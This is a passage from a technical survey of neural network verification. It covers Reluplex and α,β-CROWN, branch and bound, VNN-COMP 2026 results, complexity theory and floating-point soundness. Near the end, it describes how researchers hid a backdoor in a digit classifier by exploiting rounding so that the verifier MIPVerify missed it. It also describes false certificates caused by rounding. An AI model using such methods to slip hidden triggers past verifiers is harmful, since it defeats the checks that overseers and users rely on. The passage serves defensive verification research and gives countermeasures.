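The ten safety properties took far longer. Property 1 limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, in about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and timed out on the other four. It also timed out on property 7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. For the properties it settled, the deepest nesting of splits averaged between 21 and 69, although each network has 300 ReLUs. The size of the input set also affected running time. Around one test point, proving robustness took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and just over four hours at 0.1.

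In 2026, α,β-CROWN took about two seconds to answer many of the ACAS Xu questions, using a graphics processor. Katz and others had by then developed Reluplex into a broader framework, Marabou. Marabou did not enter the 2026 competition, but its team supplied the benchmark on slanted digits.

### A ReLU as an integer constraint

Gurobi and similar optimisers solve mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. One such variable is enough to describe an unstable ReLU exactly. Let l < 0 < u be the limits on its input z, let a be its output, and let d be either 0 or 1. The constraints are

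a ≥ 0  
a ≥ z  
a ≤ ud  
a ≤ z − l(1 − d).

The value of d indicates which case the neuron is in. When d = 1, the second and fourth constraints force a = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. When d = 0, the first and third force a = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0.

The optimiser begins by letting d take any value between 0 and 1. The four constraints then describe exactly the triangle from the previous section, so the first bound for the running example is again 3. One relaxed solution that reaches this bound has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and both integer variables at 0.75. Since these variables must be 0 or 1, the optimiser picks one of them and solves the problem once with that variable set to 0 and once with it set to 1.

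The constraints contain the limits l and u, so loose limits make the triangle larger and the search longer. Ladner and colleagues report that, for smaller networks, α,β-CROWN combines an integer formulation by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake with tight limits from α-CROWN.

### Branch and bound

Integer programming is one form of branch and bound. The same search works with any sound method of computing bounds, and bound propagation makes it much faster. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole problem. If the bound is too loose, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part, and it repeats this until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. For y ≤ 2.5 in the running example, the search goes as follows.

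| Case | y within the case | Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) | 3 | split on z₁ |
| z₁ < 0 | ReLU(z₂) | 2 | proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | z₁ + ReLU(z₂) | 3 | split on z₂ |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0 | z₁ | 2 | proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ | 2 | proved |

Splitting on z₁ is not enough, because for z₁ ≥ 0 the upper line for the other neuron gives

y ≤ z₁ + z₂/2 + 1 = 3x₁/2 + x₂/2 + 1,

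which is still 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. After the split on z₂, three cases cover the whole square. Each has a bound of 2, so the property holds.

A failed bound also provides an input to test. The relaxation of the whole square reaches 3 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, but the network outputs 2 there, so this is not a counterexample and the search continues. If the network's output had exceeded 2.5, the search would have ended with "violated".

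*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the reduction with a network of four ReLUs. Fixing the sign of every ReLU's input would produce 16 cases, but the search finished with five, after nine bound computations. The number of cases depends heavily on which neurons the verifier splits, so at each step verifiers score the unsplit neurons and split the one with the greatest estimated improvement.

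Engineers can usually reuse the finished tree of cases after changing the network slightly, for instance by rounding its weights to save memory. In the same example, Ugare and colleagues started from a pruned version of the tree and needed three bound computations instead of nine. On full-sized problems, reusing trees made verification 2.4 times as fast on average for MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu.

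Verifiers can also split the input set. In the running example, cutting the square at x₁ = 0 and then cutting the right half at x₂ = 0 leaves three rectangles with bounds of 4/3, 2.5 and 2.5, which are just tight enough to prove the property. Proving a limit of 2.1 would take more rectangles, but the three sign cases would still be enough. Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, which have five. For a CIFAR-10 image, halving the range of every colour value once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

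### Using the conditions of a case

Ordinary bound propagation computes the bound over the whole input box and ignores the conditions that define a case. This caused no problem in the table above, but it does for the other property from the previous section, y ≥ x₁. When z₁ and z₂ are both at least 0, y equals 2x₁, so y − x₁ = x₁. Over the whole square, x₁ can be as low as −1, but in this case it cannot be negative, because z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁.

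A linear programming solver could take the two conditions into account, but running one for every case is slow. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes a way to build them into bound propagation. For a case with z ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts βz from the quantity it wants to bound from below, where β is any number that is not negative. Within the case, this can only lower the result, so the bound remains valid. Here,

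y − x₁ ≥ x₁ − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂ = (1 − β₁ − β₂)x₁ − (β₁ − β₂)x₂.

With β₁ = β₂ = ½, both terms vanish and the bound is 0, which proves the property for this case. For a case with z < 0, the verifier adds βz instead.

The verifier tunes β by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN tunes its slopes, and can bound many cases at once on a graphics processor. If it runs out of time, the bounds it has already computed remain valid.

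### Why the number of cases can explode

A network built from max functions shows how hard the search can get. The function max(x₁, x₂) from the previous section uses one ReLU. For inputs between 0 and 1, its triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Splitting on the ReLU closes this gap, because the output is x₁ in one case and x₂ in the other, and neither exceeds 1.

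A larger network can add up the outputs of n copies of this function, each with its own two inputs. The total never exceeds n, and the verifier must prove that it is at most n + 0.25. Each copy that the verifier has not split adds 0.5 too much to the bound, so a single unsplit neuron makes the proof fail. Each final case must therefore fix all n signs, which gives 2ⁿ cases. For n = 100, checking a billion cases per second would take about 40 trillion years.

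A person would bound each copy separately and add up the results. The constraint ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, from the previous section, has the same effect. With one such constraint per copy, the relaxation gives the exact maximum of n without any splitting. In integer programming, such a constraint is called a cutting plane. It excludes some of the false solutions that the relaxation allows, but no real ones. α,β-CROWN uses two cutting-plane methods. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes to bound propagation, and BICCOS derives them from the search. For example, if the verifier has shown that no counterexample has d₁ = d₂ = 1, then every remaining counterexample satisfies d₁ + d₂ ≤ 1, and this inequality can tighten the bounds in other cases.

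NeuralSAT uses the same kind of information in logical form. It treats the sign of each neuron as a true-or-false variable and searches the way modern solvers for logical formulas do. Suppose it has fixed the signs of twenty neurons and its bounds rule out a counterexample. It then looks for a smaller group of those signs that is enough to rule one out. If the signs of neurons 3 and 17 suffice, NeuralSAT records that they cannot occur together and skips every later case that contains both. This technique, called conflict-driven clause learning, is most useful when conflicts involve few neurons. In the network of maxima, every conflict involves all n neurons, so each recorded conflict excludes only one of the 2ⁿ cases.

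### What the tools settled in 2026

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions in all. On each benchmark, the best tool receives 100 points and the others receive points in proportion, so the highest possible total is 2,400. These were the leading seven:

| Tool | Score | Questions settled | Share of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 93.8% |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 92.1% |
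| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 78.2% |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 59.0% |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 52.7% |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 60.7% |

Bright settled more questions than NNV or CORA but entered only 11 benchmarks, which limited its score. Penalties for wrong answers also affected the ranking, especially for NeuralSAT. The extended track had another 245 questions on six benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them.

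The share of 93.8% is somewhat flattering. Nearly a third of the questions come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose sentence classifiers have about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases), and the two best tools settled all 1,080 of its questions. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN's share is 90.9%. Its results also vary widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
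| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

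The traffic sign benchmark uses networks that round their internal values to +1 or −1. All 36 answers the tools gave on it were counterexamples, so no tool proved any property of these networks.

### Why parameter counts mislead

α,β-CROWN handled the largest network in the table without difficulty, but it failed to solve 77 of 200 cases on vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The number of parameters mainly determines how long it takes to compute one bound. The number of bounds a proof needs depends on how many neurons are unstable and how loose their relaxations are.

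The questions about VGG16, an image classifier, range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. A change to one pixel reaches only a small patch of the early layers, so most neurons there keep the same sign. The 18 proofs don't show that verifiers can handle large input perturbations on a network this size. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but many of their weights are zero and the verifier has only two inputs to split.

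The transformers are small versions of the architecture behind language models, with two or three layers and three attention heads. Attention multiplies values that all depend on the input, and its softmax function involves exponentials and division. Fixing a sign does not make these operations linear, so the verifier must split their ranges into pieces, and each piece still needs a relaxation. The questions are also harder because the benchmark excludes images on which an attack succeeded and images that a simple CROWN-like method could verify. The VGG16 benchmark has no such filter. One other entrant, ACT, answered "holds" to all 200 transformer questions, but the competition does not check such answers unless another tool finds a counterexample, and ACT incurred ten penalties elsewhere.

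The ReluSplitter benchmark tests the effect of unstable neurons with networks rewritten to have more of them while computing the same function. Some of its 120 questions are about unmodified networks. SuperSimple, which never splits, settled 52 of the questions, while α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 120.

### Progress since 2025, and the questions that remain

α,β-CROWN also won the previous year's competition, settling 2,575 of 2,699 questions, or 95.4% (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Its share was slightly lower in 2026 because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, and several of the additions were hard. On the 16 benchmarks used in both years, its share rose to 96.5%.

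Most of that gain came from CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN went from settling 129 of 200 questions to settling 160. The organisers draw new images each year, but a jump of 15 percentage points is too large to be luck. It made no progress on the vision transformers, settling 125 questions in 2025 and 123 in 2026. NeuralSAT came second in 2025. In 2026 a newcomer, vibecheck, took second place and finished within 3% of the winner's score.

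Time often limits the verification of ordinary image classifiers trained to be verifiable. On the six certifiably trained networks described earlier, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions (5%), after 1,000 seconds each. Those questions alone used nearly 35 days of computing. The competition took 60 questions from this set, deliberately including many of the slow ones, and allowed an average of six minutes for each. α,β-CROWN settled 38, vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

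## How hard verification is in theory

Branch and bound needs 2ⁿ cases for the sum of n maxima, although a few cutting planes make that problem easy. But complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no verifier can be fast on every network, because such a verifier would also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

### NP, coNP and reductions

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length n of its input, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have efficient algorithms. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that an efficient algorithm can check. Deciding whether a large sudoku has a solution is a problem in NP, because a filled-in grid proves that it does. coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have such proofs.

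A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, a fast algorithm for B also solves A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. An efficient algorithm for a single NP-complete problem would show that P = NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

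Reductions usually start from 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", such as "not X₀, or X₁, or not X₂". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true.

### A logical formula as a network

Katz and colleagues reduced 3-SAT to verification in the Reluplex paper. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and small building blocks called gadgets compute the logic:

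not(a) = 1 − a  
or(a, b, c) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)  
and(a₁, …, aₘ) = a₁ + … + aₘ.

The "and" gadget outputs m exactly when all m clauses output 1. For the clause above, the gadgets combine to

or(1 − x₀, x₁, 1 − x₂) = 1 − ReLU(x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1).

| x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | Input to the ReLU | Output | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | false |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | true |
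| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | true |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | −½ | 1 | undefined |

The ReLU keeps the output at 1 even if two or three parts of the clause are true. The last row shows a problem with fractional inputs. Three variables allow eight different clauses, and no assignment satisfies all eight, because each assignment makes one of them false. Yet when every input is ½, all eight gadgets output 1. The input set X cannot exclude such points, because linear inequalities that allow both 0 and 1 also allow everything in between.

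The network itself therefore has to detect fractional inputs. For this purpose, Katz and colleagues added ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input and required the result to be at most ε. They meant this to keep x within ε of 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange noticed that every x between 0 and 1 meets the condition when ε is at most ½. Their replacement is

bool(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

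which equals |x − ½| − ½ and is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Now let the unsafe outputs be those where every bool gadget gives 0 and the "and" gadget gives m. The network has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, so deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-hard.

The problem is also in NP, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. The original argument did not show that, when counterexamples exist, at least one has reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange show this by choosing the sign of each ReLU's input, which leaves a linear program with rational coefficients. If such a program has a solution, it has one with reasonably few digits. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore NP-complete, and deciding whether a property holds is coNP-complete. These results assume exact arithmetic, rational weights, and sets of inputs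 and unsafe outputs described by linear inequalities. If NP and coNP differ, as most researchers believe, some true properties have no short proof, so their certificates must be long.

### Small and narrow networks

The same reduction works with a single hidden layer and a single output. Sälzer and Lange restrict the inputs to [0, 1] and let the network compute

y = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − the sum of a clause's three parts),

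where the first sum runs over the n variables and the second over the m clauses. The first sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1, and any false clause then lowers y. So y can equal n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. This takes 2n + m ReLUs. In deeper networks, three different values for the weights and biases are enough for NP-hardness: zero, any one positive number and any one negative number.

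Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) show in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification remains coNP-complete even when ReLU networks are limited to four units per layer, with any number of layers. Networks one unit wide have an efficient algorithm, and the case of width two is open.

Limiting the number of unstable neurons to a fixed k makes verification efficient, however many inputs the network has. A verifier can solve one linear program for each of the 2ᵏ sign combinations.

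### Few inputs

The search is also limited when a network has few inputs. Each ReLU in the first layer divides the input space in two, along the points where its input is zero. In the running example, two such lines cut the square into four pieces, and the network is linear on each. In general, n ReLUs cut a d-dimensional space into at most about nᵈ pieces, and each later layer can cut every piece again. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, by Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), describes an algorithm that lists all the pieces and solves a linear program on each. For a network with h hidden layers of width n, the running time is nʰᵈ times a polynomial in the size of the problem, which is polynomial if h and d are both fixed.

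An ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 ReLUs each. The first layer divides the five-dimensional input space into at most 2.4 million pieces, and each later layer can divide every existing piece into at most 2.4 million more, so the whole network creates at most about 10³⁸ pieces. That is far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) sign combinations, but still far too many to list.

A running time such as 2ᵈ · N³, where N is the size of the problem, would be better, because d would affect only a constant factor and not the exponent of N. Problems that can be solved in running times of this form are called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues show that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist here, even for one hidden layer and the simple question of whether the output is ever positive. They start from the multicoloured clique problem. Given a group of people, each wearing one of k colours,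 the task is to choose one person of each colour so that all those chosen know each other.

The network has only k inputs, one per colour. Each person has a number from a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which no two pairs have the same sum. For each colour, a group of ReLUs outputs 1 when the input equals the number of someone wearing that colour, and falls to 0 nearby. For each pair of colours, another group outputs 1 when the two inputs add up to the sum of the numbers of two people who know each other. With three colours, the six outputs can add up to 6 if three people, one of each colour, all know each other, and to at most 5 otherwise. After subtracting 5, the network's output can be positive only if such a trio exists.

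Because the reduction turns k people into k inputs, a fixed-parameter algorithm for verification would give one for the clique problem. That would contradict the conjecture that some problems in W[1], the class containing the clique problem, are not fixed-parameter tractable. With more hidden layers, verification is hard for higher classes in the same hierarchy. If the number of layers can grow, it is NP-hard even for networks with one input.

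Froese and colleagues also concluded that listing the pieces is essentially the best possible method. That conclusion assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. Less than two months after Froese and colleagues revised their paper, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their AI models had refuted the hypothesis, according to Voss (2026), *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*. The claim of optimality therefore no longer has support. The NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness results don't use the hypothesis, and the refutations don't show that P = NP. They don't speed up verifiers either, since Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on formulas with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables.

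### Approximate answers

Engineers could often work with a rough upper bound on the output, but even a rough bound is hard to guarantee. Approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any constant factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. The proofs construct networks for which it is hard to tell whether the maximum is positive, and even an estimate correct to within a factor of a million would answer that. Bournez and colleagues prove a similar result for absolute error. For networks of width four with outputs between 0 and 1, finding the worst-case output to within any fixed error below ¼ is NP-hard.

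These theorems also apply to bound propagation. Unless P = NP, for any given factor, every efficient method of computing sound bounds is off by more than that factor on some networks. This limit is broader than the convex relaxation barrier described earlier, which applies to particular kinds of relaxation.

### Noise in the weights

The networks in these reductions have weights of exactly 1 or ½, an arrangement that training would never produce. If the hardness depended on these exact values, a little random noise might remove it. This happens with the simplex algorithm, which takes exponential time on specially constructed problems but becomes fast on average when the numbers in them are changed slightly at random.

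Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that exact verification can remain hard after random noise is added to a network's parameters. An adversary chooses a network. Each weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, and the result is clipped to [−2, 2] and rounded. No sound and complete verifier can have an expected running time that is polynomial for every network the adversary might choose, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer and at most three inputs to each unit.

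The proof gives each clause three ReLUs that reward true parts and one that cancels any excess:

| True parts of the clause | Reward | Cancelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Rounding a fractional input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the reduction needs no bool gadgets. The maximum output over all inputs is one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies. Soltanalian then uses a theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose m clauses can all be satisfied at once from formulas where at most nine tenths can be. If the threshold is halfway between the two cases, the maximum is at least m/60 away from it. The noise shifts the output by at most about m/110 on average. Both quantities grow in proportion to m, so the margin stays larger than the average shift as formulas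 grow, and the chance that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8).

The theorem rules out only the explanation that hard cases are so fragile that noise would make them easy. It does not imply that networks from ordinary training are hard to verify, because the adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added.

In this model, the verifier is given the noisy weights before it starts. The problem changes if the weights are known only to lie within certain intervals, for example because of memory faults, and the property must hold for every choice of weights in those intervals. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that this is hard even for networks with no ReLUs, which are easy to verify when the weights are known. Unknown weights in successive layers multiply one another, so the verifier has to solve systems of polynomial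 equations instead of linear ones. Deciding whether some permitted weights violate the property is complete for the class ∃ℝ, which contains NP and is probably larger.

Wurm also classifies the complexity of detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network misbehave on every input they are added to. The question is whether there is a trigger that works for all inputs. If each part of the trigger takes one of a fixed set of values, the problem is complete for the class one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Unless that hierarchy collapses, a polynomial number of ordinary robustness checks cannot solve it.

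### Smooth activations and repeated networks

With smooth activations such as tanh, fixing the sign of a unit's input no longer makes the unit linear. Exact verification then involves equations with exponentials, and whether any algorithm can always decide these depends on unproved hypotheses. Bournez and colleagues therefore study a version with a tolerance δ. The verifier must report a violation if some output comes within δ of the unsafe set, and must report safety if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable.

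This version is NP-complete for networks of width six. The theorem covers any continuous activation that is not a polynomial, has a nonzero derivative at some point, and is efficient to compute with a known limit on its steepness. These activations include tanh, the sigmoid and GELU, which is common in language models. The theorem does not extend to softmax or attention. With the tolerance, the problem is about as hard as exact verification of ReLU networks.

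A controller such as ACAS Xu runs repeatedly, and its earlier advisories affect its later inputs. Bournez and colleagues study the simplest form of this loop, where a ReLU network of width four takes its own output as its next input. They ask whether any starting point in a box ever reaches an unsafe region. The difficulty of this question depends on the time limit T.

| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
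|---|---|
| T, written as T marks | NP-complete |
| T, written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| None | undecidable |

In the first row, the input is as long as the number of steps, so simulating the loop takes only polynomial time. In binary, 30 digits can specify a billion steps. NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP and contains problems that provably have no efficient algorithm, so the result in the middle row does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture. Undecidable means that no algorithm gives the correct answer in every case, however long it runs.

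In the proof, the network simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A single number stores half of the tape in base 4, with the digit 1 for a zero and 3 for a one. For example, the bits 0, 1, 1 become 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64. The number is at most ½ if its first digit is 1 and at least ¾ if it is 3, and this gap lets a continuous function tell the two digits apart. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the digit moves on to the next symbol. A box of starting points also contains numbers with other digits, so the network uses one of its four values to flag any invalid digit it reads. Whether the loop reaches the unsafe region then depends on whether the machine halts, which no algorithm can decide in general.

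The construction needs numbers with unlimited digits. A program that stores four 32-bit numbers has at most 2¹²⁸ states and must eventually repeat one, so its behaviour is decidable in principle. The network also magnifies small differences fourfold each time it moves along the tape. Bournez and colleagues expect bounded-time questions to be easier for networks that never magnify differences, but have not proved it.

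### Does hard in the worst case mean hopeless in practice?

Verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer, with a few units per layer, or with only three different weights, and random noise does not make it easier. Sälzer and Lange conclude that useful classes of networks with efficient exact verification are unlikely to exist. The theorems apply equally to a network trained to act as a verifier. Early SMT encodings showed exponential growth in practice too.

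NP-hardness concerns the hardest networks to verify at each size, and engineers don't need to verify those. Katz and colleagues made this point when they introduced Reluplex, noting that solvers for logical formulas often perform well even though their problem is NP-complete. Their own results support this, since Reluplex needed fewer than 40,000 splits per network on average to check property 1 of ACAS Xu, even though each network has 2³⁰⁰ possible sign combinations. Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, which the reductions don't take into account.

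Competition results are weaker evidence than they seem, because people choose benchmarks that current tools can partly solve. We can infer little from a score of 93.8% about networks that nobody submitted. Still, the tools' successes show that verification can be hard in the worst case without being hopeless in practice. The theorems rule out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every network. Predicting how long a particular proof will take requires knowing more about the network and the property.

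### What makes an instance hard

Troxell and colleagues propose a difficulty profile for this purpose, made up of five measures. They estimate the profile from sampled inputs and interval bounds, without running a verifier. The margin is the amount by which an input satisfies the property. In the running example, the margin is 2.5 − y.

| Measure | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin | Smallest margin found by sampling | 0.5 |
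| Relative gap | How far the interval bound falls below that margin, divided by the margin | 4 |
| Unstable fraction | Share of units whose input can have either sign | 1 |
| Local regions | Logarithm of the number of different slopes found | log 4 ≈ 1.4 |
| Effective dimension | Number of inputs that share the margin's sensitivity | 1.25 |

The effective dimension at a point depends on the margin's slope with respect to each input. It is the square of the sum of the slopes' absolute values, divided by the sum of the squared slopes. It equals 1 if only one input affects the margin there and r if r inputs affect it equally. In the running example, the four pieces of the square give 1, 2, 2 and 0, which average 1.25.

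The researchers then ran verifiers on networks built to be robust and on oval21, an older benchmark of image classifiers. The table shows how many instances four of the tools settled correctly. The time limit was ten minutes for each constructed instance and six minutes for each oval21 instance.

| Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layers reduce the whole box to one point (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
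| Radius close to the largest safe one (31) | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 |
| Pairs of unstable units, at least one always active (14) | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| oval21 (30) | 15 | 20 | 18 | 8 |

The instances in the first row took about four to six seconds on average, and the part of the network after the collapse can be arbitrarily large without affecting the property. In the second row, the margin is small by design. The third row combines a high unstable fraction with loose bounds and a high effective dimension, and the choice of tool matters most there. PyRAT settled all 14 of these instances but did worst on oval21. All the tools ran on CPUs, which put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because its design relies on GPUs.

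No single measure explains the timeouts. The unstable fraction had little effect when the effective dimension was low, perhaps because splitting a few inputs is then enough. Seven consecutive oval21 instances had an effective dimension above 1,000, and at most two of the five tools tested could prove any one of them. On a benchmark of MNIST classifiers, the last 16 instances had unusually loose bounds, with relative gaps of at least 200,000. One family of constructed networks had an effective dimension near zero and only one slope in the samples, yet the tools slowed down or timed out as the relative gap grew.

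These are correlations on a few hundred instances, and the measures do not put a lower limit on running time. There is little theory to add to them so far. Verifying a network with k unstable neurons takes at most 2ᵏ linear programs, a bound that is useful when k is 20 but far too large to be useful when k is 2,000. Bournez and colleagues list the complexity of verification in terms of unstable neurons as an open problem.

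## Exact arithmetic in the proof, rounded arithmetic in the program

The methods described so far treat a network as a function on exact real numbers. Deployed networks usually run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, and some hardware uses 16-bit or 8-bit formats, so the program computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. Most verifiers also compute in floating point, so the proof itself can be wrong. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV all assume exact arithmetic in the network and in their own calculations.

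### Why the order of a sum matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Neighbouring numbers are about 0.0000001 apart just above 1, and 8 apart near 100,000,000. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store, so 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

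Each unit in a network adds up many products, and even ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways. Software picks an order that suits the hardware. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking the results of neural network computations, lists reordered sums, merged operations and scheduling among the reasons the same network can give different outputs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) explains that ONNX, the file format in which the competition distributes its networks, does not fix the order of operations. A network file therefore does not define a single floating-point function.

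Rounding can change whether a property holds, even in the running example. If x₂ = 1 and x₁ lies between 10⁻⁹ and 1, the output in exact arithmetic is y = 1 + x₁, so the property y > 1 holds. But a program using 32-bit floating-point arithmetic outputs exactly 1 when x₁ = 10⁻⁸, which violates the property.

The property y ≤ 2.5 still holds on the whole square when the program rounds. Rounding changes the result of each addition by a factor of at most 1 + u, where u = 2⁻²⁴, and the ReLU adds no error. Every path to the output passes through two additions, and the exact maximum is 2, so the program's output is at most 2(1 + u)², which is less than 2.0000003.

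When a program adds n products, the rounding error is at most about n·u times the sum of their absolute values, whatever order they are added in. Here u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error from rounding a single result. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, n·u is about 0.0002 in 32-bit arithmetic. In the usual 16-bit format, u is 2⁻¹¹ and n·u is 1.5, so the bound is useless.

### Rounding inside the verifier

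In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used the order of addition to hide a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. The backdoor shifts the classifier's answer to the next digit whenever the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For such images, one neuron computes 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1, which switches the backdoor on. The verifier MIPVerify, which uses integer programming, passed the problem to a solver that lost the 1 to rounding, despite working with 53 binary digits.

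At a radius of 0.1, an attacker can always brighten that pixel enough to trigger the backdoor, so the network is not robust on any test image. MIPVerify reported possible attacks on only 4.38% of the images, the same share as for the original network. Exact arithmetic would have revealed the backdoor, but MIPVerify missed it because it rounded its calculations.

Zombori and colleagues also found that changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion defends against this attack. The two huge weights then no longer cancel, and the backdoor either stays off permanently or becomes detectable by the verifier, each about half the time. When the backdoor remained active, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of the test images. The noise did not affect the classifier's accuracy. A different numerical attack might survive this defence.

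Ordinary networks can also receive false certificates. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, but a computer may round that distance up. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (*Getting a-Round Guarantees*, 2022) searched the floating-point numbers next to the boundary for inputs that changed class within the certified distance. They succeeded for up to 23% of MNIST images with a linear classifier and up to 15% with a neural network. These figures depend on also using floating-point arithmetic to measure how far each input was moved. When they used a guaranteed upper bound on that distance instead, fewer attacks succeeded, but some still did. Some of the certified distances were wrong only in about the thirteenth decimal place, which matters little unless someone relies on the exact boundary.

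More recently, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot ran current verifiers on nine competition problems, with the attacks that tools normally try first turned off. On a CPU, α,β-CROWN answered "holds" for two problems on which other tools found counterexamples. PyRAT made the same two mistakes on a GPU. Tsao and Talbot attribute the mistakes to rounding, but they did not rule out ordinary software errors, and α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark with its competition settings. Troxell and colleagues also found numerical tolerance problems in popular verifiers, using networks with known answers.

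### Rounding inside the network

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for images that a running network misclassified despite a proof of robustness. They darkened each test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then found the permitted image closest to changing class and made tiny random changes to it. They tried 64 images with five programs for computing convolutions, the main operation in image classifiers, and found a misclassified image in 82 of the 320 cases. The program that uses a fast method called Winograd convolution had the most failures, with 32.

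The darkened images were designed so that MIPVerify could barely prove them robust. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, could not prove any of the MNIST ones robust, so it produced no false proofs for them. This protection fails if an attacker can also design the network. Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN's proof was wrong on all five programs.

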